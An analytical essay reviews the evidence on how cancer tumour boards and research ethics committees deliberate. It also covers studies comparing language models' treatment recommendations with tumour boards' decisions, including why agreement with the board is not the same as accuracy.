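Simple before-and-after studies have reported some very large improvements. *Cancer Multidisciplinary Team Meetings* cites one on oesophageal cancer in which five-year survival rose from 10% to 52% after a hospital introduced regular meetings. The hospital introduced a specialist team at the same time, and deaths from surgery fell from 26% to 5.7%. The meetings may have steered some frail patients away from an operation they would not have survived, but the new team may also have been better at operating.

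Other studies compare patients a board discussed with patients it didn't. Doctors may not refer someone who is already dying, which makes the board's patients look healthier. These comparisons are also subject to immortal time bias, because only patients who live until the board meets can be discussed.

Suppose a hospital diagnoses 110 people and its board has no effect on survival. Ten die before the board can meet. The board discusses 50 of the other 100, and half of each group of 50 survive the year. One-year survival is then 25 out of 50, or 50%, for patients the board discussed, and 25 out of 60, or 42%, for the rest, because the ten early deaths all count among the patients it didn't discuss.

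A Swedish study, *Multidisciplinary team meetings improve survival in patients with esophageal cancer*, checked for this bias by measuring survival from 21 days after diagnosis, the median time to a meeting, which excludes the earliest deaths. But half of the meetings were later, so some of the bias could remain. By contrast, *Impact of a Multidisciplinary Head and Neck Tumor Board* compared 412 patients with cancer of the larynx and found no effect on survival.

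In Kočo and colleagues' review, twelve studies found that survival improved with a board and three found no significant difference. That count isn't very informative, because the reviewers rated the risk of bias as serious or critical in 39 of their 41 studies and had too little information to rate the other two. A randomised trial would help, but Kesson and colleagues point out that boards had become too widespread for one to be possible. The reorganisations that brought in tumour boards probably saved lives, but nobody has shown how much of the improvement came from the discussion.

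### What members mention about the patient

A meeting should bring out tacit patient information better than a file does. Wihl, Rosell and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Medical and Nonmedical Information during Multidisciplinary Team Meetings in Cancer Care*. They sat at the back of 30 meetings at a Swedish university hospital and noted everything members said about the patient apart from the cancer and its treatment. The table gives the share of 336 discussions in which each subject came up.

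| | Brain tumours | Liver and bile duct cancer | Soft-tissue sarcoma | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other illnesses | 50.9% | 71.4% | 21.5% | 48.5% |
| Physical condition | 77.5% | 36.9% | 33.9% | 48.2% |
| Psychological state | 10.8% | 11.5% | 4.5% | 8.9% |
| Patient's preferences | 7.8% | 2.5% | 2.7% | 4.2% |

Some of this variation makes sense. Liver operations are hard on the body, so a weak heart matters more, and a brain tumour can affect whether someone can manage daily life. Members may also have left out illnesses that had no bearing on the decision. Wihl and colleagues didn't check the patients' files, so they couldn't tell how often members left out something important. When members mentioned an illness, they were often vague. A surgeon learns little from "diabetes" without knowing how well the patient controls it.

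Patients' preferences came up for 14 patients out of 336, which is harder to excuse. Other countries have similar results. Hahlweg, Didi and colleagues watched boards discuss 249 cases in Hamburg (*Process quality of decision-making in multidisciplinary cancer team meetings*, 2017). The case history got the highest possible quality rating in 94% of cases, but nobody mentioned the patient's views in 86%. In Britain, Purushotham reports in *Multidisciplinary team meetings in cancer care need to change* that only 14% of the discussions Cancer Research UK observed included anything about the patient beyond the cancer.

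Board members don't always realise how little their discussions cover patients' preferences. In *Multi-disciplinary team meetings for lung cancer in Norway and Denmark*, Gouliaev, Berg and colleagues (2024) surveyed all 13 Danish lung cancer boards, and nine replied that patients' preferences were at least partly represented at their meetings. The researchers then observed 47 discussions at three of the Danish centres, and information about the patient's view got the lowest possible score in every one.

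Their practical explanation is that both countries have sped up lung cancer diagnosis so much that the board often meets before anyone has told the patient about the cancer. No member can report what a patient wants if the patient doesn't yet know there is a decision to make. To account for the patient's wishes, the hospital would have to talk to the patient before the meeting or treat the board's recommendation as provisional.

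The information members do pass on is often an impression. In 11.3% of the Swedish discussions, someone passed judgement on the patient, with remarks such as "very nice gentleman", "much drama around the patient" and "has a sensible wife". Wihl and colleagues think such comments are usually irrelevant. Some are, but "has a sensible wife" may be a clumsy way of saying that someone is at home to help during chemotherapy. Doctors often mix useful tacit information with their like or dislike of the patient.

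### Who speaks

A board can't pool what its members know if most of them say nothing. Cancer Research UK's *Expert cancer meetings are under growing pressure* (2017) describes 624 discussions that researchers observed at 24 meetings. The discussions lasted three minutes and had three contributors on average, and more than half of them were over within two minutes.

Soukup and colleagues looked at which professions took part in the 24 discussions. British guidelines expect surgeons, oncologists, radiologists, pathologists and specialist nurses to contribute to every case. All five professions spoke in only two discussions, and just two or three spoke in 13 other discussions. On the gynaecological board, five of the eight discussions were between a surgeon and a pathologist.

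When nurses stay silent, the main loss is tacit information about patients, because nurses often know how a patient is coping at home. The nurses spoke in 11 of the 24 discussions and never helped state the decision. Specialist nurses attended three of the six Danish and Norwegian meetings and didn't join the discussion of any case.

The 24 discussions are a small sample, chosen from 822 partly for their sound quality and similar length. Silence can also mean agreement, and a straightforward case may need only two people. Still, a board with 15 members often works as a conversation between two or three of them. The others can interrupt if they hear something wrong, but that safeguard works only if they are listening. Some respondents to the Royal College of Radiologists' survey said that colleagues who joined online were often doing other work.

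Nurses do seem to make teams better. *Breast cancer teams* (Haward, Amir and colleagues, 2003) studied 72 teams in England and found that those with a higher proportion of breast care nurses performed better. If nurses say little at meetings, much of their contribution may come from their work with patients and colleagues between meetings. Replacing the meeting with software wouldn't necessarily remove that contribution, unless the hospital also cut nursing posts.

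Adding more professions to a meeting may not improve it either. In *Improving the effectiveness of multidisciplinary team meetings for patients with chronic diseases*, Raine, Wallace and colleagues (2014) observed 370 meetings of 12 teams and checked whether patients received the treatment the team had planned. The odds of this were 25% lower for each additional profession at the meeting. If a plan had an 80% chance of going ahead, one more profession would lower it to 75%. The sample included heart failure, memory clinic and mental health teams, and the effect may differ between diseases. Teams may also bring in more professions for patients who are harder to treat, although the researchers adjusted for several differences between patients.

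### Recommendations that doctors later abandoned

When a board overlooks something important, the problem may come to light after the meeting. *Analysis of clinical decision-making in multi-disciplinary cancer teams* (Blazeby, Donovan and colleagues, 2006) compared 273 decisions about cancers of the upper digestive system with the patients' hospital records. In 41 cases (15%), the patient did not get what the board had decided. A later British study found the same for 71 of 363 recommendations (19.5%).

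| | Blazeby and colleagues | Later study |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's other illnesses | 18 | 32 |
| Patient's choice | 14 | 13 |
| New clinical information | 8 | 24 |
| No clear reason | 1 | 2 |
| Total abandoned | 41 of 273 | 71 of 363 |

New clinical information includes things the board could not have known, such as a later test result. Apart from those cases, about 12% of recommendations in both studies were overturned because of other illnesses or patient choice. Observers seldom or only sometimes hear these two subjects discussed at meetings.

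Neither study recorded who noticed the problem. But a patient's refusal can emerge only when somebody talks to the patient, and the first person to do so after the meeting is usually the clinician who explains the recommendation. That clinician can also see if the patient is too breathless for major surgery. Individual clinicians seeing patients in the clinic therefore probably found much of what the board missed.

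In the later study, patients usually started treatment 24 days after the meeting. The median wait was 35 days when doctors had to replace the board's recommendation with another active treatment.

The 12% figure could overstate or understate the board's errors. A board that recommends surgery and expects the patient to have the final say hasn't made a mistake if the patient says no. But doctors abandon a recommendation only when somebody notices a problem. Patients who hear about one option and gratefully accept it, as many of Hamilton's did, don't appear in these figures, even if they would have chosen something else.

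The published reasons also don't show whether the missing facts were in the patient's file. A language model reading the whole file might well catch heart disease that everyone had overlooked in the records, but not a problem that only the family doctor knew about. So we can't tell from the 12% how many of the abandoned recommendations software could have prevented.

### Taking routine cases out of the meeting

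England has already tried removing deliberation for some patients, without using AI. By the time of Cancer Research UK's report, British boards were holding 1.4 million discussions a year, and the number had been rising by 20% a year. The charity proposed that a smaller group use agreed protocols to handle straightforward cases, so that the full board could spend longer on complicated ones. In 2020, NHS England issued guidance on "streamlining" meetings along these lines. Under this approach, a patient whose cancer fits a standard pathway gets the standard treatment without a full discussion.

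The evidence on how boards work makes it look reasonable to send routine cases down a standard pathway without discussion. A two-minute exchange between a surgeon and a pathologist involves little deliberation, and boards seldom change plans that doctors are sure about. The danger is in misjudging which patients are routine. A common tumour at an early stage may look like a standard case until someone mentions that the patient has kidney failure or can't travel to daily radiotherapy. The person sorting the cases depends on the referral form, which often lacks detail. A hospital that sorts patients by their tumours alone would send some of the patients who most need discussion down the standard pathway.

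Few boards have fully adopted the guidance. The survey ran from May to July 2025, five years after the guidance was published, and only 46% of those who answered the question had heard of it. Of those who had, 13% said their boards had fully implemented it and 51% said their boards had partially implemented it. So only about 6% of respondents knew of the guidance and reported that their board fully followed it. The survey didn't measure what happened to patients on standard pathways, so it can't show whether streamlining is safe.

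When the survey asked what would improve tumour boards, the most common suggestion, with 410 mentions, was to choose more carefully which cases to discuss, so lack of enthusiasm doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to doing this. One respondent thought that about 80% of cases could follow standard pathways. But others described resistance to change, and the report notes that defensive medicine leads some doctors to refer patients who don't need a discussion. One respondent whose board had adopted streamlining reported fewer repeat discussions and more time for patients who needed it, but thought it worked only in teams whose members trusted one another.

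Most members still value the meetings. In the survey, 87% agreed that the meetings ensure diagnosis and treatment follow best practice, and 70% thought them the most effective way to achieve good outcomes. Respondents mentioned tailoring treatment to patients' needs and preferences as a benefit 353 times, which is hard to reconcile with how seldom observers hear those preferences. One dissenter wrote that the meetings "miss one major component: the patient". The respondents were volunteers, and people who care about tumour boards were probably more likely to take part.

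Members also value benefits that a study of recommendations wouldn't measure. Pathologists find out whether colleagues have understood their reports, junior doctors learn, and surgeons and radiologists who know each other from the meeting can sort out an urgent problem by phone. If an AI system took over the recommendations and the hospital stopped holding meetings, these benefits could disappear even if the measured quality of decisions didn't fall.

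The survey collected 693 comments on AI. In 327, people were open to trying it, in 281 they were unsure, and in 85 they disliked the idea. They suggested using it to help with clinical decisions (123 mentions), handle administration (113) and process routine cases (84). Some worried about accuracy (35), but the most common concern was that hospitals should fix their basic digital equipment first (78). A third of respondents had problems with the technology they already used, and some who joined meetings by video could barely hear their colleagues.

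## Language models tested against tumour boards

Researchers at several hospitals have given language models the files of patients their tumour boards discussed, then compared the models' recommendations with the boards'. Some asked experts to grade both, but more often they measured concordance, the share of cases in which the model made the same recommendation as the board. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, so the findings most likely to last are about what the files contained and how researchers scored the answers.

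### Outside graders in Split

In *Evaluating Large Reasoning Models Versus Human Multidisciplinary Teams in Lung Cancer Decision-Making*, Viculin, Vrdoljak and colleagues (2026) report the result most favourable to a model. They took 100 consecutive lung cancer cases from the board at the University Hospital of Split in Croatia and gave each file, without the board's conclusion, to OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each model recommended further scans, further tissue tests and treatment. Two lung oncologists from other hospitals graded the models' answers and the board's decisions from 1 to 5, first separately and then by consensus. The board learned of the comparison only after it had discussed the first 50 patients.

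| | First 50 patients | Second 50 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Board, overall grade | 4.14 | 4.34 |
| GPT-5-Thinking, average of three grades | 4.90 | 4.79 |
| GPT-5-Thinking, overall usefulness | 4.82 | 4.50 |
| GPT-5-Thinking, treatment only | 4.82 | 4.46 |
| DeepSeek, average of three grades | 4.56 | 4.54 |

Viculin and colleagues compared the first two rows, which measure slightly different things. The board got a single overall grade, while GPT-5-Thinking's average includes its very high marks for suggesting scans and tissue tests. The model's grade for overall usefulness is more comparable to the board's grade. On that measure, the model's lead was still large for the first 50 patients (0.68) but only 0.16 for the second 50, which is well within the margin of error.

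The two oncologists who graded the answers also disagreed about the board. Before they conferred, they gave its decision the same grade in only 31% of cases. One's average grade was 4.26 and the other's was 3.30, although the published margin of error for the stricter grader (3.23 to 4.15) suggests that the lower average should be nearer 3.7. With either figure, the gap between the two graders was about as large as the gap between GPT-5-Thinking and the board.

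So many grades were at or near 5 that the scale could barely separate good answers from excellent ones. High averages can also hide rare dangerous answers. The graders gave GPT-5-Thinking 2 or less for treatment or usefulness in 3 cases, and DeepSeek in 16. In one case, a model recommended immunotherapy for a patient with an aortic aneurysm and a blood clot, without discussing the risk to the blood vessels. Viculin and colleagues give no matching count of the board's worst decisions, so we can't tell whether GPT-5-Thinking's rate of three in 100 is better or worse than the doctors'.

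The blinding was also not very secure. The texts carried no labels, but an oncologist could easily guess which ones came from a model, because the prompt told the models to write in standard sections and doctors recording a board's decision tend to be brief. In a similar test at a German hospital, the board's recommendations had a median length of 20 words, while one model's had a median of 256.

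Length may also have affected the grades directly. The graders judged the board partly on completeness and on how well it followed guidelines, and the prompt told the models to cite guidelines. A board writing for colleagues who attended the meeting has little reason to list routine tests. If it departs from a guideline because the patient lives alone and couldn't cope with the side effects, it may lose marks unless somebody wrote the reason down.

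Still, the Split study used real, untidy files and graders with no stake in the board's reputation. Its results suggest that experts reading written recommendations rate GPT-5-Thinking's at least as highly as those of a working tumour board.

### A live board in Mainz

The German test instead examined whether a model can improve a decision the board has already made. Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, ran two small models, Google's Gemma-3-12b and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, on an ordinary laptop so that patients' data stayed inside the hospital. The board in Mainz discussed 17 patients as usual and reached a decision on each before reading the models' recommendations. The ethics committee of the state medical association required this order and allowed the board to change a decision only if a model identified something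 the board had overlooked or misjudged.

The board changed one recommendation out of 17, after Gemma flagged an incidental finding on a CT scan that nobody had followed up. The finding was already in the file, so software that doesn't tire should catch this kind of oversight. With only 17 patients, the true rate of such changes could be anywhere from almost zero to 29%.

Members also filled in anonymous questionnaires. They thought Gemma's answer could improve the decision in 30% of ratings and called it potentially hazardous in 27%. For gpt-oss the figures were 23% and 17%. These are shares of individual ratings, so one bad answer could account for several hazard ratings. The broad definition of a hazard included advice that might indirectly delay a diagnosis.

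Some errors were basic. The models misclassified biopsies as operations to remove the tumour, and sometimes failed to account for earlier radiotherapy that was in the documents. In seven cases gpt-oss gave no clear treatment recommendation and called for more tests. A larger model would probably avoid many of these mistakes, but hospitals that can't send records to an outside company may be limited to models they can run themselves.

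Because the board had already decided, members may have been reluctant to reopen a case, which would make the models look less useful. But deciding first also protected the board from automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's advice. The study can't show what would happen if members read the model's answer first, or if there were no board to catch the hazards.

### Measuring agreement

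The other studies mostly measured agreement between the models and the boards. ESMO Daily Reporter's *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?* (2026) describes a cancer hospital in Hyderabad where the board and ChatGPT assessed 106 patients in parallel. Two studies looked at pancreatic cancer. *Concordance between GPT-4 and a multidisciplinary tumor board in pancreatic cancer* (Gehrisch, Kirkgöz and colleagues, 2026) followed patients in Hamburg, and *Large Language Model Versus Multidisciplinary Team* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed past cases in Leshan, China. The largest study, *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* (2026), looked at colorectal cancer in Ankara.

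| | Cases | Model | What had to match | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyderabad | 106 | GPT-4 or GPT-5 | Answer to the main clinical question | 54.7% full, 33% partial |
| Hamburg | 45 | GPT-4 | One of four strategies | 73.3% |
| Leshan | 125 | ChatGPT-5.2 | One of five strategies | 95.2% |
| Ankara | 300 | Gemini 2.5 | One of six strategies | 85.0% |
| Mainz | 17 | Gemma-3-12b | Aim of treatment (cure or palliation) | 94% |
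| Mainz | 17 | Gemma-3-12b | All first-line treatments, in the same priority | 35% |

The two Mainz rows describe the same answers. Gemma nearly always agreed with the board about whether to aim for a cure, but usually disagreed about how to go about it. A concordance figure means little unless the reader knows how finely the researchers divided the options.

The 95.2% agreement also depends on which patients Liu and colleagues included. The Leshan board had discussed 269 pancreatic cases, and they used the 125 that had complete information and met their other criteria. They note that the excluded cases may have been harder. The stage of the cancer also determines much of the recommendation at this level of detail. ChatGPT matched the board for all 22 patients whose cancer had spread, but a one-line rule recommending palliative treatment for them might have done as well. Liu and colleagues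 didn't test a simple rule or a guideline alone, and they call 95.2% an upper bound.

Hamburg's figure is lower partly because its test was harder. Gehrisch and colleagues enrolled patients as they came to the board and did not fill in information missing from their files. GPT-4 agreed with the board on 90% of patients for whom it recommended palliative drug treatment, but on only half of those for whom it recommended more tests. When given the abstracts of 41 major studies, it agreed with the board on no additional cases.

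In Ankara, Gemini received a full set of colorectal cancer guidelines with each file. Its recommendations differed from the board's most often on surgery, cancers that had come back and the most advanced disease. Two senior board members, who didn't know which model had written an answer, judged 83.7% of Gemini's recommendations safe and those for the other 49 patients risky or harmful.

Those judges sat on the board whose decisions served as the standard, and nobody rated the safety of the board's own recommendations. The share of answers they called safe was close to the share that fully agreed with the board. The figures were 83.7% and 81.7% for Gemini. For the medical model MedGemma, they were 62.3% and 57.0% at one setting and 62.7% and 62.3% at another. The answers that differed from the board's may really have been unsafe, or senior doctors may find it hard to see a plan as safe when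 their own board didn't choose it.

Besides measuring concordance, the Hyderabad study recorded which answer was preferable when ChatGPT and the board partly agreed. ChatGPT's was preferable in 21 cases and the board's in 14. If each were equally likely to be preferred, a split at least that uneven would occur about three times in ten, so this is weak evidence that ChatGPT was better, but reasonable evidence that many of the differences weren't simply ChatGPT's mistakes.

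### Why agreement is not accuracy

In a systematic review, *The utility of large language models in oncological multidisciplinary team meetings*, Prabhakaran, Bell and colleagues (2026) compare models with the board's decision, which they call the "gold standard". Liu and colleagues more carefully call their board an operational reference standard. The difference matters because concordance counts every departure from the board as the model's failure.

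Suppose a model and a board agree on 90 of 100 patients, and each patient has one right answer. Let $s$ be the number of agreements in which both are wrong, $m$ the number of disagreements in which the model is right, and $b$ the number in which the board is right. Then the model is right for $90 - s + m$ patients and the board for $90 - s + b$. Concordance is 90% in every row of this table.

| | Shared errors ($s$) | Model right ($m$) | Board right ($b$) | Model's accuracy | Board's accuracy |
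|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model made every error | 0 | 0 | 10 | 90% | 100% |
| Board made every error | 0 | 10 | 0 | 100% | 90% |
| Many shared errors | 12 | 5 | 5 | 83% | 83% |

Errors that the model shares with the board are plausible, and they are the most worrying because a concordance study would not reveal them. In the two British studies that tracked recommendations after meetings, doctors abandoned about 12% of them because of the patient's other illnesses or wishes. A model that copied those boards perfectly would have scored 100% while repeating all the recommendations that doctors later abandoned.

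Many patients also have more than one reasonable option, so a model and a board can disagree without either being wrong. To interpret a concordance figure, we need to know how often another competent doctor would have agreed with the board. *Assessing ChatGPT-4 as a clinical decision support tool in neuro-oncology radiotherapy* includes this comparison. On whether 101 patients should have radiotherapy, ChatGPT-4 agreed with the board in 76% of cases and an independent specialist agreed in 90%. The difference was significant, but the realistic target for the model was about 90%, not 100%.

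Comparing the model's and the board's recommendations with guidelines can help sort their disagreements. Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, assessed ChatGPT's agreement with guidelines and with the board separately for 30 patients. If a model and the guideline both differ from the board, the board may have made a mistake or may have had a good reason to make an exception, and someone has to find out what its members knew to tell which.

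### What was in the file

In all of these studies, people had already done much of the board's work before the model started. Radiologists had read the scans, pathologists had described the tissue, and someone had gathered the results. In Leshan, two researchers then extracted the relevant facts into a standard summary, and a senior specialist resolved their disagreements. The files from Split were closer to ordinary records, with missing details and results out of order, but staff had still prepared them for a meeting.

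The models in Split received written reports, not the scans. If a radiologist had missed a tumour, neither model could have found it. Boards sometimes correct a misread scan, as happened with many of the patients referred to the American breast cancer clinic. A comparison that starts from the written report leaves out that part of their work.

The models also had no access to anything said at the meeting. Hamburg offers a rare look at the consequences, because Gehrisch and colleagues investigated all 12 disagreements. They traced three to the referral:

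- One patient had already had three failed biopsies, which the referral didn't mention. GPT-4 recommended another attempt to get tissue, while the board moved on to drug treatment before surgery.
- Another referral wrongly said that the cancer had spread. GPT-4 recommended palliative treatment. The board wanted to examine a suspicious spot on the lung first, since the tumour was otherwise removable.
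- A third gave a high level of a tumour marker that had since returned to normal.

In the second case, following GPT-4's advice could have denied the patient a chance of a cure. A more capable model would probably have made the same recommendation, because the file recorded the cancer as having spread. These cases are evidence that a real board used information the model lacked. But at least some of that information was elsewhere in the hospital's records, so a model with access to the full record might have found it without any discussion.

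Four other disagreements had more to do with GPT-4's reasoning. In one, according to the scan report, poor image quality made it impossible to tell whether the tumour could be removed, but GPT-4 recommended removing it anyway. Gehrisch and colleagues found no clear cause for the remaining five disagreements.

None of the 45 Hamburg files recorded what treatment the patient wanted, and only one mentioned weight loss. In Split, 43 of the 100 patients had a documented performance status, the standard score for how well someone manages daily life. The models therefore lacked much of the unwritten information about patients that a meeting is supposed to supply. Boards seldom mention patients' preferences either, so a model could ignore a patient's wishes and still agree with the board.

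### Simulated boards

Stifini, Della Penna and colleagues (2026), in *Role prompting modulates linguistic style but not clinical decision structure*, tested whether several simulated specialists could imitate a board's recommendations better than one model could. They used GPT-5 on 100 past cases from a hospital in Tübingen, Germany, 20 for each of five cancers of the digestive system. They sorted recommendations into nine types of treatment and counted how often GPT-5's matched the real board's.

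| Arrangement | Agreement with the real board |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 told to act as a whole board | 83% |
| Three specialists reason in turn, then agree | 82% |
| Surgeon alone | 84% |
| Medical oncologist alone | 84% |
| Radiation oncologist alone | 78% |
| Majority vote of the three separate specialists | 87% |

The simulated discussion did no better than a single answer. The vote matched the real board most often, but the differences between the six arrangements weren't statistically significant. The vote matched the board in seven cases where the whole-board prompt didn't, and the reverse happened in three. A larger study might find a small benefit from voting.

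The roles changed GPT-5's wording much more than its decisions. In the surgeon role, it discussed surgical matters in 94% of its answers, but in 61% it also made treatment decisions that belonged to another specialty. All three roles recommended the same type of treatment in 72 cases. Answers that included another specialty's decisions agreed with the real board more often (88%) than those that stayed within the role (76%). GPT-5 has an oncologist's knowledge even in the surgeon role, so telling it to behave like a narrow specialist may only make it less likely to use that knowledge.

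The errors were also strongly correlated. If the three specialists had missed the real board's answer independently, at the rates in the table, all three would have missed it in $0.16 \times 0.16 \times 0.22 \approx 0.6\%$ of cases. All three missed it in 11 of the 100 cases. The vote failed in only two others, so even a discussion that always settled on the best of the three answers would have raised agreement only from 87% to 89%. GPT-5 may have been right and the board wrong in some of the 11 cases, but concordance counts those as errors too.

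This test provides little evidence about whether discussion between models can be useful in general. One model wrote all three specialists' parts in a single response, using the same file for each. None of the specialists could contribute a fact the others lacked or correct a colleague's independent reading of the case. Members of a real board differ in their training and often in what they know about the patient, and assigning job titles in a prompt creates neither difference.

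### What a hospital would gain

The savings could be very large. GPT-5-Thinking cost about 0.8 US cents per case in Split. At that price, the 1.4 million tumour board discussions held in Britain each year would cost about $11,000. The earlier estimate of £100 million a year for British meetings is roughly £70 per discussion. Half of that pays for preparation, though, and a model needs a well-prepared file at least as much as a board does.

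A model can also review the last patient on the list as thoroughly as the first because, as Viculin and colleagues point out, it isn't under a human team's time pressure. This is an advantage over boards that spend two or three minutes on a patient at the end of a long meeting. It can check every file for missing tests before the meeting, when there is still time to do them. Buhr and colleagues thought this was the most promising use of their models. Preparation took about 15 minutes per case, including running both models.

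Models can add useful suggestions even when their main plan matches the board's. In Hamburg, GPT-4 offered extra recommendations in 28 of the 33 cases where it matched the board, and experts judged them relevant and accurate in 20 of those cases. The concordance figure doesn't include these suggestions.

Models may help most where no good board exists. A patient at a small hospital may get a plan from one doctor who rarely sees that type of cancer. A model could greatly improve that doctor's plan even if it were somewhat worse than the Split board. None of these studies compared such doctors working with and without a model.

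### A trial that would settle the question

In a better trial, the board and the model would first assess the same patients at the same time, without seeing each other's answers. Researchers would record the meeting and list every fact someone mentioned that was not in the file. They would then run the model again in a fresh session with those facts added.

If the second run matched the board's plan where the first had not, the missing information would explain the difference. The hospital might then be able to replace that part of the meeting by using a model to question the clinician who knows the patient. If the second run still differed, independent specialists could judge the two plans after an editor had rewritten both to the same length and format. The specialists should also see the recorded facts, so that they don't penalise a sensible exception to a guideline.

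Expert judgement could not establish which plan was better for patients. Researchers would have to randomise patients between the two plans, because each patient can receive only one. They could do this when the board and the model disagree and both the patient and the treating doctor find either plan acceptable. The doctor could still change the assigned plan after seeing the patient, and researchers would record those changes along with complications, survival, quality of life and whether the patient later regretted the choice.

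Randomising only the patients on whom the board and the model disagree would make the trial much smaller. Suppose that half of patients survive for two years, that the board and the model disagree about 15% of them, and that the better plan raises survival in that 15% by ten percentage points. If researchers randomised everyone, the overall difference in survival would be only 1.5 points, and they would need about 17,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If they randomised only the patients in dispute, they would need about 390 in each group for the same chance, which they could find by screening roughly 5,200 patients. Buhr and colleagues calculate that 240 patients would be enough to compare how often doctors think two models could improve a board's decision.

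The trial would also have to follow the patients for whom the board and the model recommended the same plan. If doctors later abandoned many of these plans, or patients came to regret them, that would be the first direct evidence that the board and the model share errors.

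## Research ethics committees and proposals to automate their review

Research ethics committees get much less feedback on their decisions than tumour boards, where doctors can follow what happens to the patients. They rule on a study before anyone has enrolled, and nobody learns what a refused study would have done. They also work mostly from documents and seldom meet the people who will take part. Clinicians on a tumour board know things about the patient that a model doesn't. Ethics committee members usually lack that kind of knowledge about participants, so ethics review looks easier to automate than cancer care.

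### What the committee decides and who sits on it

The Common Rule, the main American regulation on research with people, sets out what a committee must consider. *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule?* (Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2012) groups its criteria under seven headings: minimising risk, comparing risk with benefit, selecting participants fairly, obtaining informed consent, monitoring the data for safety, protecting privacy and protecting vulnerable people. A careful reader can check several of these by finding the right passage in the application, but someone has to judge whether the knowledge to be gained is worth the risk, because no passage settles that.

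*IRB membership* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020) requires a committee to have at least five members with varying backgrounds. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) requires at least one member whose main concerns are scientific, one whose main concerns are not, and one with no tie to the institution, personally or through close family. Nobody with a conflicting interest in a study may take part in reviewing it.

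The scientist on the committee should notice if a trial is too small to give a usable answer, since its participants would then take risks for nothing. The outside member has no stake in the institution's grants or reputation. The non-scientist reads the consent form more as a participant would. Guidance from HHS, the federal health department, classifies members by how their training, background and occupation would incline them to view scientific activities, so the non-scientist is there to offer a different point of view.

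Non-scientists on ethics committees tend to see their job narrowly. In a survey of committees at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, nearly three-quarters of non-scientists thought their primary duty was to review the consent document, according to *Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH*. *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards* (Lidz, Simon and colleagues, 2012) found that community members seldom served as a study's main reviewer and were hesitant about the role. When they did review an application, they were more likely than other members to focus on confidentiality. In discussions of studies they had not reviewed, they played a much larger part than other members and talked more about what the consent form disclosed. The researchers thought community members provided a non-scientific view more than they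 represented the community.

A language model would have trouble replacing the lay member. In the simulated tumour boards, GPT-5 kept an oncologist's knowledge even when prompted to act as a surgeon, and a model told to read like a layperson will still understand the jargon. It can estimate a reading level and list the difficult words, but it won't get confused while reading a consent form and be able to tell the committee where. However, a lay member who has read consent forms every month for ten years isn't a typical participant either.

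### How members reach agreement

Laura Stark, a social scientist, spent a year studying three American boards. In *The Curious Case of IRB Voting* (2012), she reports that members typically began a meeting with serious disagreements about the applications, but their final votes were almost always unanimous. They reached agreement by deciding whose claim to knowledge was best. Some members cited facts, such as a recent article with similar failure rates. Others relied on personal experience ("my father would not understand this form") or on professional experience with similar participants. Professional experience tended to be the most persuasive.

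A language model could supply published facts better than most members can. It would have more difficulty replacing the researcher who has worked with similar participants and knows how they react, because much of that knowledge is never published. Such knowledge is the closest thing an ethics committee has to tacit patient information and, as with the surgeon's "very good 87", the other members can't check it.

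Unanimity could mean that the best argument won or that the less confident members gave in. WCG, a company that runs commercial review boards, writes in *The Science of Meetings* (2022) that when an influential member speaks first and forcefully in favour of a controversial study, the board often approves it even though a majority had planned to vote against it. This is the company's impression, not a measurement, but it fits the hidden-profile experiments, in which groups did worse if members announced their preferences before exchanging facts.

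Rank also affects whether members raise objections. An interviewee in *From anonymity to “open doors”* described a new member who was appalled by a colleague's poorly planned study but unwilling to approach him outside the meeting. "We just kind of limped along with it," the interviewee said. A model has no career to protect, so it could raise the objection for the new member.

*Behind Closed Doors* (Stark, 2011) also examines how boards reason by analogy from their own earlier decisions, or local precedents. Which new problems a board notices depends partly on its individual members, who work out remedies by drawing on the experts among them. Suppose a member once objected to researchers phoning patients at home, and the board required a letter first. Years later the board may still require letters, even though that member has left and a board across town never discussed the issue. By following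 precedent, a board saves time and treats similar applicants alike, but it can also preserve one person's worry or oversight for a long time.

### What the discussions leave out

Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues recorded 20 meetings at ten leading American medical centres between 2006 and 2009. They read each application for relevant criteria that the applicant hadn't adequately addressed, then checked whether the board raised them. The table's figures for consent cover all 104 reviews.

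| Criterion | Reviews that needed to discuss it | Board never mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Fair selection of participants | 52 | 31 (60%) |
| Risk compared with benefit | 91 | 52 (57%) |
| Monitoring data for safety | 59 | 32 (54%) |
| Privacy and confidentiality | 52 | 13 (25%) |
| Minimising risk | 82 | 17 (21%) |
| Protecting vulnerable people | 55 | 7 (13%) |
| Informed consent | 104 | 2 (2%) |

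Members may have weighed risks against benefits silently before they voted, but then nobody else could correct them, and the board got no benefit from meeting. Lidz still thought well of the boards. "They just sometimes don't cover everything," he said in *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions*.

Consent was the only subject that boards nearly always discussed, and they questioned it or asked for changes in 88% of reviews. This effort may achieve little, because older research found that boards often changed consent forms without making them more readable or complete, according to the National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*. If a model took over the wording, members would have more time to discuss risk and benefit, though they might not use it that way.

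A few members do most of the talking in ethics committee meetings. Candilis, Lidz and colleagues (2012), in *The Silent Majority*, studied meetings at eight large medical centres and found that the chair and the primary reviewers (the members assigned to study an application closely) contributed substantially, but other members contributed little. Committees average 15 or more members in some surveys, and Candilis and colleagues suggest that smaller committees might work equally well.

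They may be right, although a reviewer who expects questions from a dozen colleagues may prepare more carefully. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* notes that silence may also mean a study is straightforward. But in the recordings, reviewers said nothing about some criteria that did need discussion, and the dozen colleagues listening often didn't raise them either.

### The same study before several boards

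Researchers can also compare how different boards handle the same study. PARITY, an international study in lower- and middle-income countries, needed approval from dozens of hospitals. *Challenges in institutional ethical review process and approval* reports that 47 of 62 sites required review by the full committee. Committees at 44 of 60 sites let the researchers proceed without individual consent, and the other 16 refused. A third of the sites also wanted a legal review.

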